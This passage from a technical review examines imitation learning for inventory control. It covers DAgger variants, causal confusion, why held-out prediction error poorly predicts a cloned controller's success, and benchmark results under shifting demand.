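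In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the clone drive until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation and takes over. Only the person's actions during the recovery become labels. They compared this with DAgger on a road with parked cars. Both methods started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The human-gated clone learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues tentatively attribute this instability to worse corrections from the driver, because the steering seems to lag when control switches at random between person and clone.

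A planner who reviews one order a day won't have this problem with lag, but may miss small persistent errors. A clone that aims for 65 instead of 70 costs more in the long run, though no single order looks alarming enough for the planner to take over.

Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, combine human-gated takeovers with noise, without asking the expert for more data. Their clone is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so it can produce different actions for the same observation. They compare these actions with the recorded corrections to estimate the direction of the clone's errors, and use simulated runs to estimate their size. They then generate altered states around each correction and label them with smooth movements back to the expert's path.

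The tests used robot arms in cluttered spaces, with an automatic planner as the expert. In the planar version, ordinary cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Over five rounds, the success rate rose from 79.9% to 87.3% with human-gated DAgger and from 82.0% to 89.3% with the calibrated version. The calibrated version's average gain over human-gated DAgger was 2.8 percentage points, about the same as the gain from the best fixed noise level chosen in hindsight. The best level fell as the clone improved, from 8–16 typical movement steps in the first round to 2–4 by the fourth. In a realistic 3D simulation, the calibrated clone succeeded in 68.8% of trials after one round and 63.4% after two, compared with 57.4% and 58.1% for human-gated DAgger, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points.

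| Method | Who acts during collection | Work for the expert | States with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Mostly the clone | Label every state | Those the clone reaches |
| Galashov and colleagues | The expert, or a mix within DAgger | Many extra queries to a program | Small changes around recorded states |
| DART | The expert, with noise | Demonstrate and correct | Near the expert's path |
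| Human-gated DAgger | The clone until a takeover | Watch, and correct when necessary | Recoveries from states judged unsafe |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | The clone until a takeover | The same as human-gated | Recoveries and a band around them |

When the stock expert can be computed, DAgger in a simulator or extra queries are the natural choices, since labels take only computing time. The other methods make more sense for a human planner. None of them updates its labels when demand changes. Policy-Calibrated DAgger depends especially on the old path, because it labels altered states with actions that steer back to it. In the shop, those labels would return the position to 70 after the right target had become 102.

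### When interaction pays: tests from 2026

Studies of language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools, add evidence on when labels on the learner's own states are worth collecting. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the teacher. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acted, and the teacher always supplied the label. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of 466 real bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark after DAgger and 22.9% after cloning. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% after DAgger and 23.4% after cloning.

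When the student acted alone throughout data collection and the teacher scored its output, the results were 23.4% and 26.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to early runs in which a weak student makes no progress, which is why DAgger mixes teacher and student control in its first rounds. As cloning continued, the smaller student's behaviour on the states it reached itself first moved closer to the teacher's and then drifted away, but after DAgger it stayed close.

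The form of the label also matters. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a teacher find the first mistake in a web agent's failed attempt and correct every step from there. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the success rate from 29.8% after cloning to 41.1% when the teacher imitated the student's writing style, but only to 33.0% when the teacher wrote in its own style. Letting the teacher take over and finish the task gave 17.5%, though a takeover did better than cloning for another student model. On five redesigned versions of the websites that the student had not seen in training, the style-matched corrections gave 35.3% to 38.8%, compared with 26.2% to 28.5% for cloning. Those redesigns changed the pages but not the users' goals, so they are closer to unfamiliar stock positions than to a new order-up-to target.

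Sriraman and colleagues tested their theory of noisy experts on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step. When the expert made no errors, cloning learned fastest. When the expert had a 20% chance at each step of starting to make errors, cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million expert interactions. Standard methods that sample the student's own attempts also failed. The variants that Sriraman and colleagues developed reached perfect accuracy by always having the student take its most likely action, so that random slips didn't lead it into useless states. In a second test, on school mathematics with a student smaller than the teacher, all the interactive methods beat cloning even without added noise.

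These results give little reason to expect much benefit from collecting expert labels interactively while demand is steady, if the expert is a consistent optimiser that the stock clone can represent exactly. There is more reason to expect a benefit if the clone is a small network or the expert is an error-prone planner.

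## Testing the clone: why a low prediction error says little about control

Suppose the shop trains two clones of the order-up-to expert and sets aside a fifth of the expert's record for testing. One clone learns to order 70 minus the inventory position, and the other learns to order the amount customers bought last period. These rules agree on every line of the record, so both clones have zero *held-out action error*, the prediction error on expert data kept out of training.

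Then a shipment of 20 units goes missing. The shop finds out on the day the shipment was due and removes it from its books. The first clone receives a position 20 units lower than usual, so it adds 20 to its next order. Those units arrive two periods later, which leaves the shop 20 units short for two periods. Each of those periods costs about 93 instead of 14, so the accident adds about 160 in all. The second clone never replaces the missing units, so the shop pays an extra 79 in every period from then on, or roughly 2,400 after 30 periods.

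### Both clones fail when demand rises

Suppose we undo the accident and mean demand rises from 20 to 30. Both clones still order up to a position of 70, when the target should be about 102. As with any perfect copy of the old rule, the shop ends up owing about 20 units and paying about 180 per period. Under an expert retuned to the new demand, it would pay 17 per period.

The position is 32 units too low on the day demand changes and still 32 units too low a year later, so the error does not compound and the total loss grows only in proportion to time.

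A manager who compares the clones' orders with the retuned expert's would miss the problem. The expert places one order that is 32 units larger than theirs, and from then on all three order what customers took last period. Over a year of daily orders, the clones' orders match the expert's on 364 of 365 days, and the expert's average order is 30.1 units, compared with 30.0 for the clones.

The comparison fails because it matches orders by date, although the expert's shop and the clone's shop are 32 units apart. From the clone's position, the retuned expert would order 32 units more than the clone every day. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* recommends a standard measure of this kind for imitation benchmarks, the share of states reached by the clone in which clone and expert disagree. Here that share is 100% with the retuned expert and zero with the old one, so the measure's usefulness depends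 on the quality of the expert. The measure also ignores the size of a mistake. A clone that orders up to 101 would also disagree with the retuned expert in every period, but at almost no extra cost.

### Why steady demand teaches so little about changes

An expert with a fixed target never responds to a change in mean demand, so its record can't teach a clone to respond. A better expert might re-estimate the mean $m$ from the last 100 periods and order up to

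$$S(m)\approx 3m+1.28\sqrt{3m},$$

which is the 90th percentile of three-period demand in its usual approximation. Around $m=20$, this target moves by about 3.25 units for each unit of mean demand. But while demand is steady, a 100-period average has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{20/100}\approx 0.45$, so the target typically moves by about 1.5 units. The rise in demand moves it by 32. In the record, the average hardly ever leaves the range from 19 to 21, and a mean of 30 lies 22 standard deviations away from its centre.

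A linear clone with the right inputs could still work. If it learned the slope of 3.25 exactly, it would raise the target by 32.5 units at a mean of 30, which is almost exactly right. A neural network would not necessarily extend the line that far. It also has little data to learn from, because 1,000 periods contain only ten averages that don't overlap.

Here, the worse clone can even have the lower held-out error. The expert's target, rounded to whole units, changes in only about 16% of periods, so the rule "order what customers took last period" matches the expert's order in about 84% of them. The rule "order up to 70" matches it in only about 27%, because the expert's target is often 69 or 71. Neither rule responds to the new demand, but the first, which scores better, also never replaces a lost shipment.

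### Why reweighting the old data doesn't help

When the inputs in use differ from those in training, statisticians often weight each training example by how much more common it has become. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* applies this idea to the clone's own errors in a family of methods called ALICE. The designer runs the clone in a simulator, estimates how much more often it reaches each recorded state than the expert did, and refits it with those weights, without needing new labels. If the weighted error is at most $\epsilon$ and the estimated weights are off by at most $\gamma$ on average, the clone does worse than the expert by at most $Tu(\epsilon+\gamma)$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $u$ is the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause. Large weights are hard to estimate, so in practice the designer often raises the weights to a power below 1, which pulls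 them closer together.

The two clones in the shop have no error on any recorded example, so their weighted error is zero under any weighting. Reweighting changes how much each label counts, but every label is still based on a target of 70.

The designer could instead reweight costs. Each old demand trace has a known cost under each clone, and weighting the traces by how likely they are at the new mean gives, in principle, the cost at that mean. For a trace with demands $d_1,\dots,d_{30}$, the weight is

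$$\prod_{t=1}^{30}\frac{e^{-30}\,30^{d_t}}{e^{-20}\,20^{d_t}}=\prod_{t=1}^{30}e^{-10}\,1.5^{\,d_t}.$$

Under the new demand, the logarithm of this weight grows on average by

$$30\ln 1.5-10\approx 2.2$$

per period. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two demand laws, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Over 30 periods it comes to about 65 nats, so a typical trace at a mean of 30 is about $e^{65}\approx 10^{28}$ times as likely under the new law as under the old one. The firm would need something like $10^{28}$ old traces before a few of them resembled the new demand.

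Short windows are more practical, because the cost of one period depends on only three periods of demand. The old and new distributions of demand over three periods differ by 6.5 nats, a factor of about 660, so ten years of daily records would contain perhaps half a dozen useful windows. But if the shop's stock follows known rules, this is unnecessary, because simulating demand at a mean of 30 is easier and far more accurate.

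### Shortcuts through past actions

The second clone's mistake is familiar from self-driving research. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a network that learns to brake from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers brake for several moments in a row, so the light predicts the next action very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it doesn't start braking for a pedestrian. A network trained without the dashboard in view drives better.

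They produced the same effect in several simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the inputs. In the video game Pong, for example, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen, which lowered both the error on held-out data and the score in play. They also cite results from a driving simulator, where a network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989), but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

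Their remedy is to test which inputs the clone should use. They train one network on randomly masked inputs, so that it can act on any subset of them, then run it with different subsets and keep the one that earns the highest reward. On two simple control tasks, this took tens of episodes. The designer can also compare the subsets by asking an expert, which took far fewer answers than DAgger on the same two tasks but didn't work on the video games. The shop has only two inputs to mask, and one simulated run with a lost shipment would show that the clone needs the position but not last period's demand.

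*Feedback in Imitation Learning* disputes the causal explanation. The previous state and action are both on record, so there is no hidden common cause, and a clone with unlimited data covering every situation would find the right rule. On this view, the network relies on an input that predicts well in the record but whose distribution shifts sharply once the clone is in control. The shop fits this account, but more data would help only if it covered new situations. The two rules would fit a million more periods of the same record equally well, and it would take something new, such as one lost shipment, to distinguish them.

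The evidence also doesn't support removing history in general. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a network with memory succeeded in 71.3% of trials on a task where two simulated arms hand over a hammer, compared with 17.3% for an otherwise similar network without memory. On another task, hanging up a tool, memory lowered the success rate from 29.3% to 19.3%. Giving the network the gripper's speed and the joint angles cut success by half or more in some cases, even though this information was accurate. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people may not act on the current observation alone, so a clone of a human expert may need history too.

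In stock control, a blind clone needs past demand to detect a change in the mean, but past demand also makes the shortcut possible. It seems better to keep the history and include disturbances in both the training data and the tests.

### How well held-out error predicts success

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018), a large early study of the question, trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator. The networks differed in training data, size, loss function and other settings. At up to eleven points in training, the researchers measured each network's squared steering error on recorded driving and its success in 25 trips. They report results for a town and weather absent from the training data, and for the half of the networks with the lower errors.

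Offline error predicted success much better when the test data included views away from the expert's path. With ordinary recordings from a forward-facing camera, the correlation between error and success had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.54 when the test data included moments after random noise had pushed the car off course. Adding two side cameras, whose images resemble the view from a car pointing the wrong way, raised it to 0.77.

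Using a different error measure also helped predict driving success. Absolute steering error correlated with success at 0.61, and the share of predictions that missed the expert's angle by more than a set fraction of that angle correlated at 0.64. In twelve comparisons between settings, the second measure identified the best driver ten times, and squared error did so six times. Even so, of two networks with similar prediction errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually by mistiming a turn. Their errors could be similar because a single large error in a curve hardly changes an average over thousands of images.

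Changing a recorded stock level does for the shop what a side camera does for a driving clone. Suppose the tester takes a recorded morning with a position of 50 and a last demand of 20, and changes the position to 30. The expert now orders 40 units, but the clone that copies last demand still orders 20, so its error is no longer zero. A programmed expert can supply thousands of these labels with little computation. However, they don't reveal the failure at a mean demand of 30 unless the tester also recomputes the expert's policy for that demand.

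*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) repeats the comparison on a real robot arm with four current types of policy. The arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained the policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations, scored 82 checkpoints (saved versions of the networks) on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with the results of 930 trials on the arm.

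Within each type of policy, those with lower prediction error succeeded more often. But error and success both improved with the number of demonstrations, and error predicted success no better than that number alone. Among policies of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, error and success were unrelated. When different types were compared at 200 demonstrations, those with higher error generally succeeded more often (rank correlation +0.90). The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of its 110 trials.

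Part of this reversal is an artefact, because the policies carried out action sequences of different lengths and errors grow with length. SmolVLA and π0.5, two policies that start from pretrained networks, used sequences of the same length. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials.

The gap arose because the arm never left its rest position in many of SmolVLA's trials. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 73% of the time, and SmolVLA's held-out error predicted success well (rank correlation −0.81). No held-out demonstration includes a failure to start, because the person demonstrating always moved the arm. A policy can even lower its error by holding still during the motionless seconds at the start of a recording. When Cowling removed those seconds from the training data for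 the type with the lowest error, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

These results come from one task on one arm, under dimmer light than in the demonstrations, and most checkpoints had only ten trials. The light matters because some of the policies started more often when it was brighter. The study still qualifies the older findings, since held-out error was informative about situations in the demonstrations and the largest failures happened outside those situations.

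A stock clone can fail to start in the same way. Suppose the shop opens with empty shelves, its customers leave instead of waiting, and the clone orders whatever the shop sold last period. The shop sells nothing, so the clone never orders anything. The expert's first order of 70 units would contradict this rule, but a designer might well delete the opening weeks from the record as untypical. Removing the start of each recording fixed the problem on Cowling's arm, but in the shop it would remove the only evidence against the rule.

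Other recent work tries to improve the offline score. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts errors only in the parts of a demonstration that matter most for the task, which according to Cowling brings the score closer to actual success. In a shop, those would be the periods when stock is about to run out, since a missing unit costs nine times as much as a spare one. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) returns to the question that Codevilla and colleagues asked and proposes a new measure for recorded driving. It also warns that scores based on estimated collisions have similar weaknesses to plain prediction error. All these scores still use the recorded expert as the standard, which is wrong for a shop whose demand has shifted.

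### Choosing between checkpoints

A designer usually saves many versions of a network during training and, in ordinary supervised learning, would naturally pick the one with the lowest held-out loss. Mandlekar and colleagues tested this rule by running every saved version in simulation. The versions with the lowest loss had success rates 10% to 100% below the best version from the same training run, and always taking the last version was no more reliable. Luck may explain part of the smaller drops, because the best of 30 or 40 versions, each tested in 50 trials, will look somewhat better than it is, but it can't explain a drop of 100%.

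In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained clones of a simulated two-legged walker under deliberately easy conditions, with 900 expert runs of 1,000 steps, no randomness in the system, and a network large enough to represent the expert. From one training update to the next, the reward could still change by more than half of its maximum while the cloning loss changed by less than 1% of its range.

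The swings persisted when every update used fresh expert data, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, which leaves some noise in the network's weights. This noise barely affects any single prediction, but over 1,000 steps the walker's own movements amplify it until some versions of the network walk and others fall. Larger batches and a rapidly shrinking learning rate reduced the swings but slowed training.

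Averaging the weights worked best. After each update $\theta_{t+1}$, the designer also updates a running average,

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1},$$

and deploys $\tilde\theta$ instead of $\theta$. Here $\gamma$ is a small number, so that the noise of many updates cancels out. This reduced the swings in every setting that Block and colleagues tried, and never lowered performance.

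The swings were much milder for two of the other simulated bodies, and absent in simple linear systems on the edge of stability. A one-product shop is more like those linear systems than like a walker, so its clones may not swing much. A network of warehouses with truck capacities and minimum orders could behave differently.

Cowling compared eleven pairs of policies, each with one policy trained with averaging and one without. The held-out error within a pair differed by at most 1.5%, and in most pairs the two policies did equally well on the arm. In two pairs, the policies trained with averaging started moving in 12 of 20 trials and those trained without it in only 2 of 20, but with so few pairs, chance differences between training runs could explain the gap.

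Cowling also found that the loss used in training can be misleading for policies that generate actions by removing noise. Measured on held-out data, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the generated actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended these runs after a tenth of the planned training. The action error worked well for deciding when training could stop and for spotting runs that had gone wrong, but it did not identify which of several trained policies would do best on the arm.

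### A test procedure for stock clones

Robotics researchers rely on offline scores because trials on a real robot are slow. A stock controller is much easier to test. As long as demand doesn't depend on the orders, the designer can replay recorded demand under any policy. Sinclair and colleagues point out that this lets designers choose between models and settings on held-out traces, much as they would in supervised learning, except that the score is the cost of running the clone. This suggests the following procedure:

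1. **Replay held-out demand.** Keep the most recent traces out of training, because random days from the middle of the record share their season and promotions with the training data. Run the clone, the expert and a simple order-up-to rule on the same traces, and compare their costs. Choose between checkpoints on some of these traces and measure the final cost on others.
2. **Disturb the stock.** Lose a shipment, add a surplus, start with empty shelves and delay some deliveries. Record the extra cost and how long it lasts. Disturbances that grow instead of fading reveal an unstable clone, and Simchowitz and colleagues proved that held-out error can fail to reveal one.
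3. **Shift the demand.** Generate traces with higher and lower means, trends, seasons and jumps, in several sizes, including some beyond anything in the record.
4. **Retune the expert for each shift** and divide the clone's cost by the retuned expert's. Report each case separately, since an average over the cases could hide a disastrous one.

One trace is not enough to compare a clone with the expert. Over 30 periods, the average cost of the shop's expert varies by about 4 from one trace to the next, which is more than the difference in average cost between the expert and a clone that aims at 65 instead of 70. Averaging over 100 independent traces reduces the uncertainty to about 0.4.

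For a clone with a target of 70, the third and fourth steps would produce this table:

| Mean demand | Clone's cost | Retuned target | Retuned expert's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 54 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 14 | 70 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 60 | 86 | 16 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 180 | 102 | 17 | 10.6 |

The clone that orders what customers took last period would produce the same table, because it also keeps the position at 70 as long as nothing disturbs it. Only the second step distinguishes the two clones, but that step isn't enough by itself. The order-up-to clone would pass it by handling every lost shipment correctly, yet it fails as soon as demand rises.

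The choice of expert also affects the comparison. A clairvoyant expert has a cost of zero in this shop, so dividing by its cost is meaningless. The retuned expert in the table uses the new mean from the first day, which no blind controller can do. For a blind clone, the tester should also compare it with an expert that estimates the mean from past demand.

The table also shows costs only after the shop has settled, so a slow controller can look perfect. The expert that averages the last 100 periods has the right target and a ratio of about 1 a hundred periods after demand jumps to 30. Until then, its cost averages about 70 per period, and the delay adds more than 5,000 in total. The test should therefore count costs from the day demand changes.

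With the old expert included in the comparison, the results also separate the two causes of failure. Writing $J_{30}$ for the cost per period at a mean of 30,

$$J_{30}(\text{clone})-J_{30}(\text{retuned})=\big[J_{30}(\text{clone})-J_{30}(\text{old})\big]+\big[J_{30}(\text{old})-J_{30}(\text{retuned})\big].$$

The first bracket is the cost of copying the old expert badly, and the second is the cost of copying an outdated expert. Suppose demand has risen and a shipment of 20 units has gone missing. Once the old expert has replaced those units, the order-up-to clone has a first bracket of zero and a second of 163. The clone that repeats last period's demand has a cost of 360, including 180 in the first bracket and the same 163 in the second. Corrective labels from the old expert could remove the 180, but removing the 163 requires labels from an expert retuned to the new demand.

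## Testing under changed demand: what the experiments found

The most detailed results for stock control come from gym-invmgmt, a benchmark by Barati and Hu. A clone trained with DAgger earned 95% of the best possible profit when demand was stationary and 33% when it wasn't. Barati and Hu take this as a sign of covariate shift. But other controllers, including some with no trained policy, also lost a third to a half of their share of the best possible profit. These results suggest that about half of the clone's drop reflects missing information about demand, and that the rest isn't necessarily due to covariate shift.

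### How the benchmark works

The larger of the two simulated networks has nine nodes, including three factories, two distributors and a retailer, and its controller sets 11 order quantities per period. The smaller is a chain of one factory, one distributor and one retailer, and its controller sets three. Profit is revenue minus the costs of buying, producing, holding stock and failing to meet demand. Mean demand is 20 before any changes, as in the one-product shop, and an episode lasts 30 periods.

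Demand follows one of four patterns:

- It is stationary.
- It repeats a volatile 30-day stretch of real sales of one item in one Walmart store, rescaled to a mean of 20.
- It combines a trend with a seasonal swing.
- It combines a trend, a seasonal swing and a sudden jump.

Unmet demand either waits to be filled or is lost, and stockouts may or may not reduce later demand. Barati and Hu left out some combinations, such as stationary demand that reacts to stockouts, which leaves 22 scenarios. Four have stationary demand, ten have changing demand that doesn't react to stockouts (two of them use the Walmart data), and eight have changing demand that does react. Each controller ran in every scenario with ten random seeds, for a total of 220 episodes per controller.

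The table gives average profit as a percentage of what a clairvoyant planner earns. "Informed" and "blind" have the same meaning as before.

| Controller | Access to demand parameters | Stationary | Changing | Changing, reacts to stockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic program | Informed | 97 | 99 | 89 |
| Stochastic program | Blind | 92 | 61 | 58 |
| Single-forecast program | Informed | 80 | 50 | 58 |
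| Single-forecast program | Blind | 78 | 36 | 52 |
| Newsvendor rule | Blind | 83 | 46 | 56 |
| (s,S) rule | Blind | 86 | 51 | 61 |
| Exponential smoothing | Blind | 84 | 45 | 55 |
| DAgger clone | Blind | 95 | 33 | 59 |
| Clone fine-tuned on stationary demand | Not stated | 84 | 3 | 25 |
| PPO-Transformer | Informed | 74 | 77 | 71 |
| PPO-GNN | Informed | 73 | 57 | 62 |

The newsvendor rule orders up to a target based on the critical ratio. The (s,S) rule orders up to $S$ once the inventory position falls to $s$. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level and trend of demand. The last two controllers were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, on demand that changed at random from episode to episode.

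The clone's 95% on stationary demand is surprisingly high, because a clone that averages a clairvoyant planner's labels should perform about as well as the single-forecast program, which scored only 78%. Something in the clone's training must have preserved useful safety stock, or the stock that averaging removes must matter less in these networks than in the shop. Barati and Hu put the clone's training settings in an appendix, and their standalone software package contains only the simulator.

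### How much of the drop missing information explains

The clone lost 62 points when demand changed. The blind stochastic program lost 31, the (s,S) rule 35, the newsvendor rule 37, exponential smoothing 39 and the single-forecast program 42. None of these five methods has a trained policy, so a mismatch between training data and the states reached cannot explain their losses. If the clone lost as many points as these methods for the same reasons, 20 to 31 points of its drop would remain unexplained.

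However, missing information accounts for only about 12 of the 42 points that the blind single-forecast program lost. The informed version still lost 30 points because it uses mean demand but not the variation around it.

The stochastic program gives a cleaner comparison because its informed version gained 2 points instead of losing any. The blind version lost 31, so the estimated effect of information is 33 points. An effect of that size would explain slightly more than half of the clone's drop and leave 29 points unexplained.

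The result also depends on whether losses are counted in points or as a proportion of the stationary score. The blind stochastic program kept about two-thirds of its stationary score. A clone that did the same would have scored 63%, which would leave 30 points unexplained. The unexplained part would be 18 points if the comparison were with exponential smoothing, and 11 if it were with the single-forecast program. "About half" is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate.

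The informed stochastic program receives the future path of mean demand, not just today's mean, so it can prepare for a jump before it happens. A blind controller cannot get this warning from past demand. Past demand can reveal a trend, though, so a blind controller with a better forecasting method might score more than 61%. Less of the clone's drop would then come from missing information and more from the clone itself.

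The clone may also have had less information than the blind stochastic program, which estimates demand from the whole history. The simulator's standard observation contains current demand, stock, orders in transit and the time period, but no earlier demand. If the clone received only this, it would have had to infer past demand from the orders in transit, and missing information would explain more of its drop.

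Over all 22 scenarios, the value of information varied widely between methods:

| Method | Blind | Informed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic program | 65.7 | 94.9 | +29.2 |
| Heuristic with a learned correction | 58.0 | 73.2 | +15.2 |
| Newsvendor rule | 56.2 | 70.3 | +14.1 |
| Echelon rule | 58.4 | 72.4 | +14.0 |
| (s,S) rule | 61.1 | 71.1 | +10.0 |
| Single-forecast program | 49.2 | 58.4 | +9.2 |
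| Exponential smoothing | 55.8 | 56.5 | +0.7 |
| Soft actor-critic | 59.7 | 39.9 | −19.9 |

The echelon rule sets a stock target for each stage of the supply chain and everything downstream of it. Soft actor-critic is another reinforcement-learning method, and its informed version did worse mainly because training went badly on the smaller network. For PPO-GNN, information changed the score by only about one point. A learned controller doesn't necessarily use the information it receives, so we can't assume the stochastic program's 33-point difference also applies to the clone. The most direct test would compare the blind DAgger clone with its informed twin. Barati and Hu trained such a twin, but their main tables don't include it.

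### Unfamiliar states or outdated actions

If covariate shift was the cause, the clone failed because it met unfamiliar states, not because the right orders had changed. The clone's own mistakes can lead to such states, but its 95% result on stationary demand suggests that those mistakes did little harm there. Changed demand may still have led it to states that no training round had covered.

The right actions changed too, and in the shop this alone can produce a drop of similar size. Suppose each unit sold earns 10 before stock costs. A clairvoyant planner has no stock costs, so it earns 200 per period at a mean demand of 20 and 300 at a mean of 30. A clone that always orders up to 70 earns 186 at the old mean, or 93% of the planner's profit, but only 120, or 40%, after the rise. This clone copies the old rule perfectly at every inventory position, familiar or not, so the whole drop comes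 from its outdated target.

In the same calculation, an expert that knows the new mean from the first day earns 94% of the planner's profit. An expert that must estimate the mean from the last 100 periods earns about 77% over the first hundred periods after the rise. Of the 54 points between the informed expert and the clone, 17 therefore come from having to learn the new mean and 37 from never learning it. The 10 per unit is an invented figure, and at 20 per unit the clone would fall only to 70%.

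*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that a clone can predict the expert's actions very well in training and still be brittle when hidden dynamics change, because it may rely on correlations that no longer hold. For a blind stock clone, the hidden variable is mean demand.

The benchmark does not include a run of the old expert with its demand assumptions fixed at the training values, which would help separate the two causes. If that expert also scored about 33%, outdated actions would explain the clone's result. *Physical AI* recommends diagnosing imitation failures by looking at data coverage, the length of history, training choices and shifts in deployment, instead of blaming supervised learning itself. The published averages do not rule out any of these four causes for the DAgger clone.

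### The retail trace and demand that reacts to stockouts

Barati and Hu report that the clone behaved much like the clairvoyant planner on the Walmart data. Because they rescaled the sales to a mean of 20, this trace tests volatility around a familiar mean more than a change in the mean. A clone with a fixed target could do reasonably well on it. They also replayed the same 30 days for every seed, so the two Walmart scenarios use a single demand trace in two different networks.

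The ten scenarios with changing demand averaged 33%, with a published standard deviation of 25 points, so the two Walmart scenarios can't have averaged much more than 80%. If they did average 80%, the other eight averaged only 21%. The clone therefore probably scored lower on trends, seasons and jumps than the overall 33%.

Strangely, the clone did much better when stockouts reduced later demand. It averaged 59% on the eight scenarios with this effect, although they have the same networks, trends, seasons and jumps as the eight synthetic scenarios without it. Most other blind controllers also did better, but by less.

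One likely reason is that losing customers brings demand back towards the level the clone was trained on. Four stockouts in a row reduce mean demand from 30 to about 20. Demand recovers much more slowly than it falls, so it tends to shrink unless at least 91.4% of periods pass without a stockout. Even the shop's expert, which runs short in about 9% of periods, would barely keep demand steady.

The clairvoyant planner is also a less reliable benchmark when demand depends on the controller's service, because it has to search for a good plan by simulation and may miss the best one. A weaker planner makes every other controller's share look larger, so the rise to 59% doesn't show that the clone handles this kind of demand well. A firm would also be unlikely to count low costs as a success if they came from driving customers away.

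### Further training on the same demand didn't help

The fine-tuned clone started by copying the clairvoyant planner and then improved its policy by reinforcement learning, but only on stationary demand. Its score fell from 84% to 3% when demand changed. The standard deviation across those scenarios was 54 points, so it made losses in some of them.

PPO-GNN used the same kind of network to process the supply graph and the same reinforcement-learning method as the other controller, but was trained on varied demand. It scored 11 points lower on stationary demand and 54 points higher on changing demand. Access to demand parameters barely affected PPO-GNN's overall score, so it is unlikely to explain much of this difference. Only one of the two controllers began as a clone, but the demand used in training seems the more plausible cause.

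Training on varied demand didn't guarantee good results either. PPO-Transformer rose from 74% to 77%, but a plain neural network trained with the same method fell from 77% to 56%, and the heuristic with a learned correction fell from 87% to 68%. But Dehaybe, Catanzaro and Chevalier found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Optimization with Non-Stationary Uncertain Demand* that policies trained on random demand and given a forecast could place near-optimal orders for forecasts they hadn't seen, at least when unmet orders are filled later.

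All these comparisons rest on few training runs. Barati and Hu mostly trained one version of each learned controller per network, and the ten seeds vary only the test episodes. Block and colleagues found that a clone's reward can swing widely between neighbouring training updates, so another DAgger clone might have scored noticeably more or less than 33%. The 25-point spread describes differences between scenarios, so it can't serve as a margin of error for training. The drop is large enough that chance variation in training is unlikely to explain all of it, but a difference of 5 or 10 points between two learned controllers is weak evidence that one is better.

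### Demand that switches back and forth

In *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, Haines and Baisa (2026) tested controllers on a single product whose mean daily demand alternates between 5 and 25. The mean has a 3% chance of switching each day, so a regime lasts 33 days on average. The controllers are given past demand but not the current regime. Unmet demand is lost.

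They compared three controllers. One was an (s,S) rule with fixed numbers, tuned separately for each delivery time. The second was a neural network that received the last five days of demand, along with stock and all orders on the way. The third received the same inputs but also had a recurrent memory, which carries information forward from earlier days. Each controller ran for 30 episodes of 5,000 days. The scores are sums of a daily profit measure squeezed between −1 and 1, so they are not amounts of money:

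| Delivery time in days | Network with memory | Network without memory | Tuned (s,S) rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1738 | 1724 | 1625 |
| 3 | 1185 | 1004 | 771 |
| 6 | 777 | 431 | 137 |
| 10 | 329 | 151 | −201 |

The (s,S) rule shows why a single stock target fails when demand changes and deliveries are slow. The best rule ordered up to 150 units when delivery took six days, but only up to 75 when it took ten. A stock of 75 covers the 55 or so units that customers want in eleven quiet days, but only about a quarter of the 275 they want in eleven busy days. A target high enough for busy periods would leave far too much stock in quiet ones, so the best fixed rule is set mostly for quiet demand.

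The network with memory outscored the one without by 181 when delivery took three days, 346 at six days and 178 at ten. Haines and Baisa conclude that memory becomes decisive as delivery times grow, because the ratio between the two scores rose from 1.18 to 1.80 and then 2.17. That ratio is misleading when both scores are shrinking towards zero.

The numbers don't support their explanation that five days of demand can't reliably reveal the regime and that the network therefore needs a longer memory. If a day with 13 or more sales requests counts as busy, a single day's demand identifies its regime correctly about 99.7% of the time. How long the regime has lasted doesn't matter, since the chance of a switch is the same every day. The network without memory therefore had almost everything it needed to act well.

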